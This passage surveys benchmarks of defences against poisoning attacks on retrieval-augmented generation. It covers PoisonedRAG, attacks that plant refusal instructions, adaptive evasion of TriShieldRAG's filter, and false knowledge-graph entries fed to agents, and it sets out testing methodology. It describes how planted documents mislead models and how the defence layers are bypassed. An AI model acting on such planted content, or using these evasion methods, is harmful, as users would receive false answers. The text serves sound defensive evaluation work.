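Comparisons of defences are more reliable when one team tests them all on the same questions. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks and seven defences. GPT-4o-mini answered each question from five retrieved texts and also judged the answers. Some of the attacks try to make the system refuse to answer, so a refusal means those attacks succeeded.

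The table lists attack success first and correct answers second, both on Natural Questions. InstructRAG prompts the reader model to examine the documents critically. The attack in the last column plants an instruction to refuse to answer.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG | Attack that causes refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62%, 27% | 85%, 15% |
| Rewording the question | 62%, 25% | 88%, 11% |
| Perplexity filter | 60%, 27% | 85%, 15% |
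| InstructRAG | 57%, 39% | 7%, 79% |
| Astute RAG | 58%, 39% | 8%, 78% |
| RobustRAG | 31%, 43% | 53%, 42% |
| TrustRAG | 5%, 68% | 1%, 75% |

InstructRAG and Astute RAG hardly reduced PoisonedRAG's success but nearly stopped the attack that causes refusals. RobustRAG did better than both against PoisonedRAG but much worse against the refusal attack. TrustRAG did best against PoisonedRAG, although GPT-4o-mini probably knew many of the answers already. RobustRAG's two figures against PoisonedRAG leave 26 percent of responses unexplained. These could be abstentions or other errors, and the difference would matter to a user.

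The corpus affected attack success as much as most defences did. When Zhang and colleagues added more texts containing the correct answers to Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate without any defence fell from 62 to 11 percent, then to 3 percent when they added still more. An attack that presents the correct answer as outdated remained more effective, with its success rate falling from 88 to 50 and then 20 percent. A defence tested only on a well-covered subject could therefore look strong because of the genuine documents around the planted ones.

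Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five of the same defences on newer models, using five attacks that each plant a single document. The table gives the success rate on Natural Questions of their own attack, in which the planted document mentions the correct answer and rejects it.

| Reader | No defence | Rewording | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | RobustRAG | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 78% | 86% | 53% | 17% | 77% |
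| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 72% | 81% | 50% | 18% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 76% | 46% | 48% | 12% | 33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79% | 64% | 18% | 41% | 12% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 55% | 19% | 36% | 15% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60% | 52% | 28% | 26% | 8% | 62% |

Astute RAG was the best defence on GPT-5.2 and the worst on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Across all the attacks and benchmarks, it kept attack success between 4 and 12 percent on GPT-5.2 but lowered it by at most nine percentage points on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A company that changes its reader model can't assume that its defence will still work.

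RobustRAG looks best on five of the six models, although some attacks still succeeded on more than 40 percent of HotpotQA questions with Llama. But the comparison doesn't include refusals or accuracy without an attack, so part of RobustRAG's lead could come from answering less often. The scoring also used text search to find the false answer, which may have made TrustRAG and Astute RAG look worse than they were if their responses mentioned that answer to reject it.

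### When the attacker knows the defence

All the attacks in these comparisons came from a fixed list, not from an adaptive attacker. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested a three-layer defence against both fixed and adaptive attacks. The first layer screens each document for suspicious features. The second reranks the retrieved documents by a trust score, based partly on how well they agree with each other. In the third, Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2 answer from the remaining documents and vote. If the models disagree too much, the system drops the least trusted document and tries again.

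The adaptive attacker kept the false passages from PoisonedRAG and made only a superficial change to the documents around them. The table shows attack success with five planted documents per question.

| | Original attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, no defence | 79% | 56% |
| Natural Questions, TriShieldRAG | 1% | 62% |
| HotpotQA, no defence | 89% | 86% |
| HotpotQA, TriShieldRAG | 10% | 85% |

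Nearly all of the defence's success against the original attack came from its first layer. Each planted document scored exactly 0.500, the minimum for blocking it, and the whole score came from a check for whether the document repeated the user's question word for word. When the documents no longer repeated the question, all 500 passed on each of the three benchmarks.

This change lowered the attacker's success on the undefended Natural Questions system from 79 to 56 percent, probably because the retriever returned fewer of the planted documents. But with the defence on, the attacker did far better by adapting. Mohanty and colleagues also point out that this attacker was weak, since it did no optimisation and never queried the retriever. The 62 percent is therefore not a worst case. The test also didn't cover the full design, because one of the first layer's three detectors was inactive throughout.

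Replaying old attacks against a new defence mainly shows whether it works on attackers who don't know about it. Mohanty and colleagues cite earlier work from other areas of machine learning in which ten detection methods each failed once an attacker optimised against them, and a later study that found the same for thirteen more defences.

### Why the other layers didn't help

If three layers each miss 20 percent of attacks and their misses are independent, 0.8 percent of attacks get past all three. If all three miss the same attacks, 20 percent get through. TriShieldRAG's second and third layers both depend on the retrieved set as a whole, so the same planted documents can cause both to miss an attack.

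The second layer favors documents that share wording with the rest of the set. The planted documents all support the same claim, so they share more wording than genuine ones usually do. On Natural Questions, they began to outrank the genuine documents once they made up about 21 percent of the set, far below the 50 percent the designers had expected. The threshold was 25 percent on HotpotQA and 56 percent on MS MARCO.

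The third layer made this worse because, when the models disagreed, the system dropped the least trusted document, which was often genuine. Mohanty and colleagues measured the effect by controlling how many of the five documents were planted.

| Planted documents | Attack success | Agreement among the models | Questions on which a genuine document was dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 of 100 |
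| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 of 100 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 of 100 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 of 100 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 of 100 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 of 100 |

The models agreed most when the attack succeeded on 99 percent of questions. They came from three companies but all read the same documents. Even with no planted documents, the third layer dropped genuine evidence on 11 questions because the models worded the same answer differently. A layer that checked who published each page could fail for different reasons and would be more likely to catch what the others missed.

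A detector that catches a single planted document can also fail when the attacker plants several. Dahal and Xiong tested two detectors that look for an unusual spread in the retrieval scores. With one planted passage, each caught 59 of 60 successful attacks on HotpotQA at a setting meant to give 1 percent false alarms. With five, the planted passages filled the whole list of retrieved passages, so none stood out, and both detectors missed all 96 successful attacks.

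### False alarms

A detector can catch every attack by flagging everything. For any warning,

odds of an attack after a warning = odds before × (share of attacks flagged / share of clean cases flagged)

A warning is useful only if the fraction in brackets is above 1. Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) measured both shares in a related setting in *Oracle Poisoning*. Their AI agents answered questions about software by querying a knowledge graph, a database of functions and the links between them. The team had inserted false entries into this graph. After an agent answered, a second prompt told it to look critically at its evidence and consider whether any of the data might be unreliable.

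With the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged both false and clean data every time. GPT-5-mini flagged 96.7 percent of each, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 73.3 percent of each. Because every model flagged clean data as often as false data, the warnings gave no information about which data was false. A test on false data alone would have made the prompt look effective.

Another prompt named the suspicious entry and asked whether an attacker could have inserted it. Given this prompt, agents that had fetched the data with a tool caught 96.7 to 100 percent of the false entries. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues call the prompt effective, but they report no test of it on clean data, so it may have made the models equally suspicious of genuine entries. A defender would also have to know which entry to ask about.

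Giving agents a second source of evidence worked better. When they could also search the real source code, where the invented function didn't exist, the share that accepted the false entry fell from 100 percent to zero for two models and to 25 percent for the third. Most of the responses that didn't accept the entry reported the contradiction. Each model had only ten runs, and the code search gave an unusually clear answer.

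How a team asks the question can change the result more than a defence does. Nine models accepted the false data in all 269 valid runs when asked a yes-or-no question about whether a security flaw had been fixed. When three of them were asked for a general security analysis, they accepted it in 3 to 55 percent of runs. GPT-5.1 never accepted the data when it was pasted into the prompt but always did when it came from a tool, so a test with pasted text would have wrongly suggested the model was safe.

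Two detectors can be compared fairly only at the same false-alarm rate, because lowering either one's threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) therefore compares ten defences on one set of documents and reports how many attacks each misses at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. The researchers also found an error in their own version of one defence, and correcting it cut that defence's false-alarm rate on medical questions from 94.5 to 3.5 percent.

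### Why rates from different studies don't compare

Four studies have measured PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions with no defence and about five planted texts per question. Zou and colleagues reported 97 percent success, Mohanty and colleagues 79 percent, and Zhang and colleagues 62 percent. Dahal and Xiong reported 92 percent when they scored by text search and 59 percent when they used a judge. The retrievers, readers, questions and scoring rules differed, so the lower figures don't mean that systems have become safer.

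The gap can be even larger for a defended system. With TrustRAG protecting GPT-4o-mini, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 5 percent of Natural Questions in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark and on 43 percent in Zhurekbay and colleagues' tests. In the benchmark, nearly all five retrieved texts were planted, which gave TrustRAG's clustering a group to find. Zhurekbay and colleagues planted only one document and used text search to decide whether the attack had worked, so both figures may be correct measurements of different things.

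*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for comparing attack success rates between studies. The first is that both studies try to measure the same quantity. Two-year survival on one drug, for example, can't be compared with three-year survival on another to decide which drug is better. The second is that each measurement is valid. A judge that counts rejected answers as endorsements fails this condition even if both studies use it. The paper's examples come from jailbreaking, attempts to make a model comply with harmful requests, but the same reasoning applies to attacks on evidence checks.

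An attack's reported success rate depends on how a study counts repeated attempts. Suppose an attack works 30 percent of the time on every question, independently at each attempt, and each study tries each question three times. A study that reports the average gets 30 percent. One that counts a question if any attempt works gets 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. One that requires at least two successes, as He did, gets about 22 percent.

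### What a convincing test includes

For a system that answers questions about local history, including the Ostrel Bridge, a convincing test would meet these conditions:

1. The testers run the same questions with and without planted documents, and with and without the defence. They publish the full responses so that others can score them again.
2. They report all four outcomes under attack, plus clean accuracy and false alarms. The clean questions include genuine corrections and press releases that several sites have reprinted, since these are the honest documents most likely to look like an attack.
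3. People check a sample of the scores, and uncertain cases stay separate.
4. The number of planted documents ranges from one to enough to fill the list, both with the county register in the corpus and without it.
5. Someone who knows the defence tries to defeat it, with a stated budget for documents and attempts. Before reporting a result, the testers confirm that the new documents really do get past the layer they target.
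6. The reader, the retriever and the way questions reach the system match those that users will have. The testers repeat the test when any of these changes.
7. There are enough questions to support the claim. If 5 of 100 attacks succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11 percent. Even if none succeed, it could still be about 3 percent.
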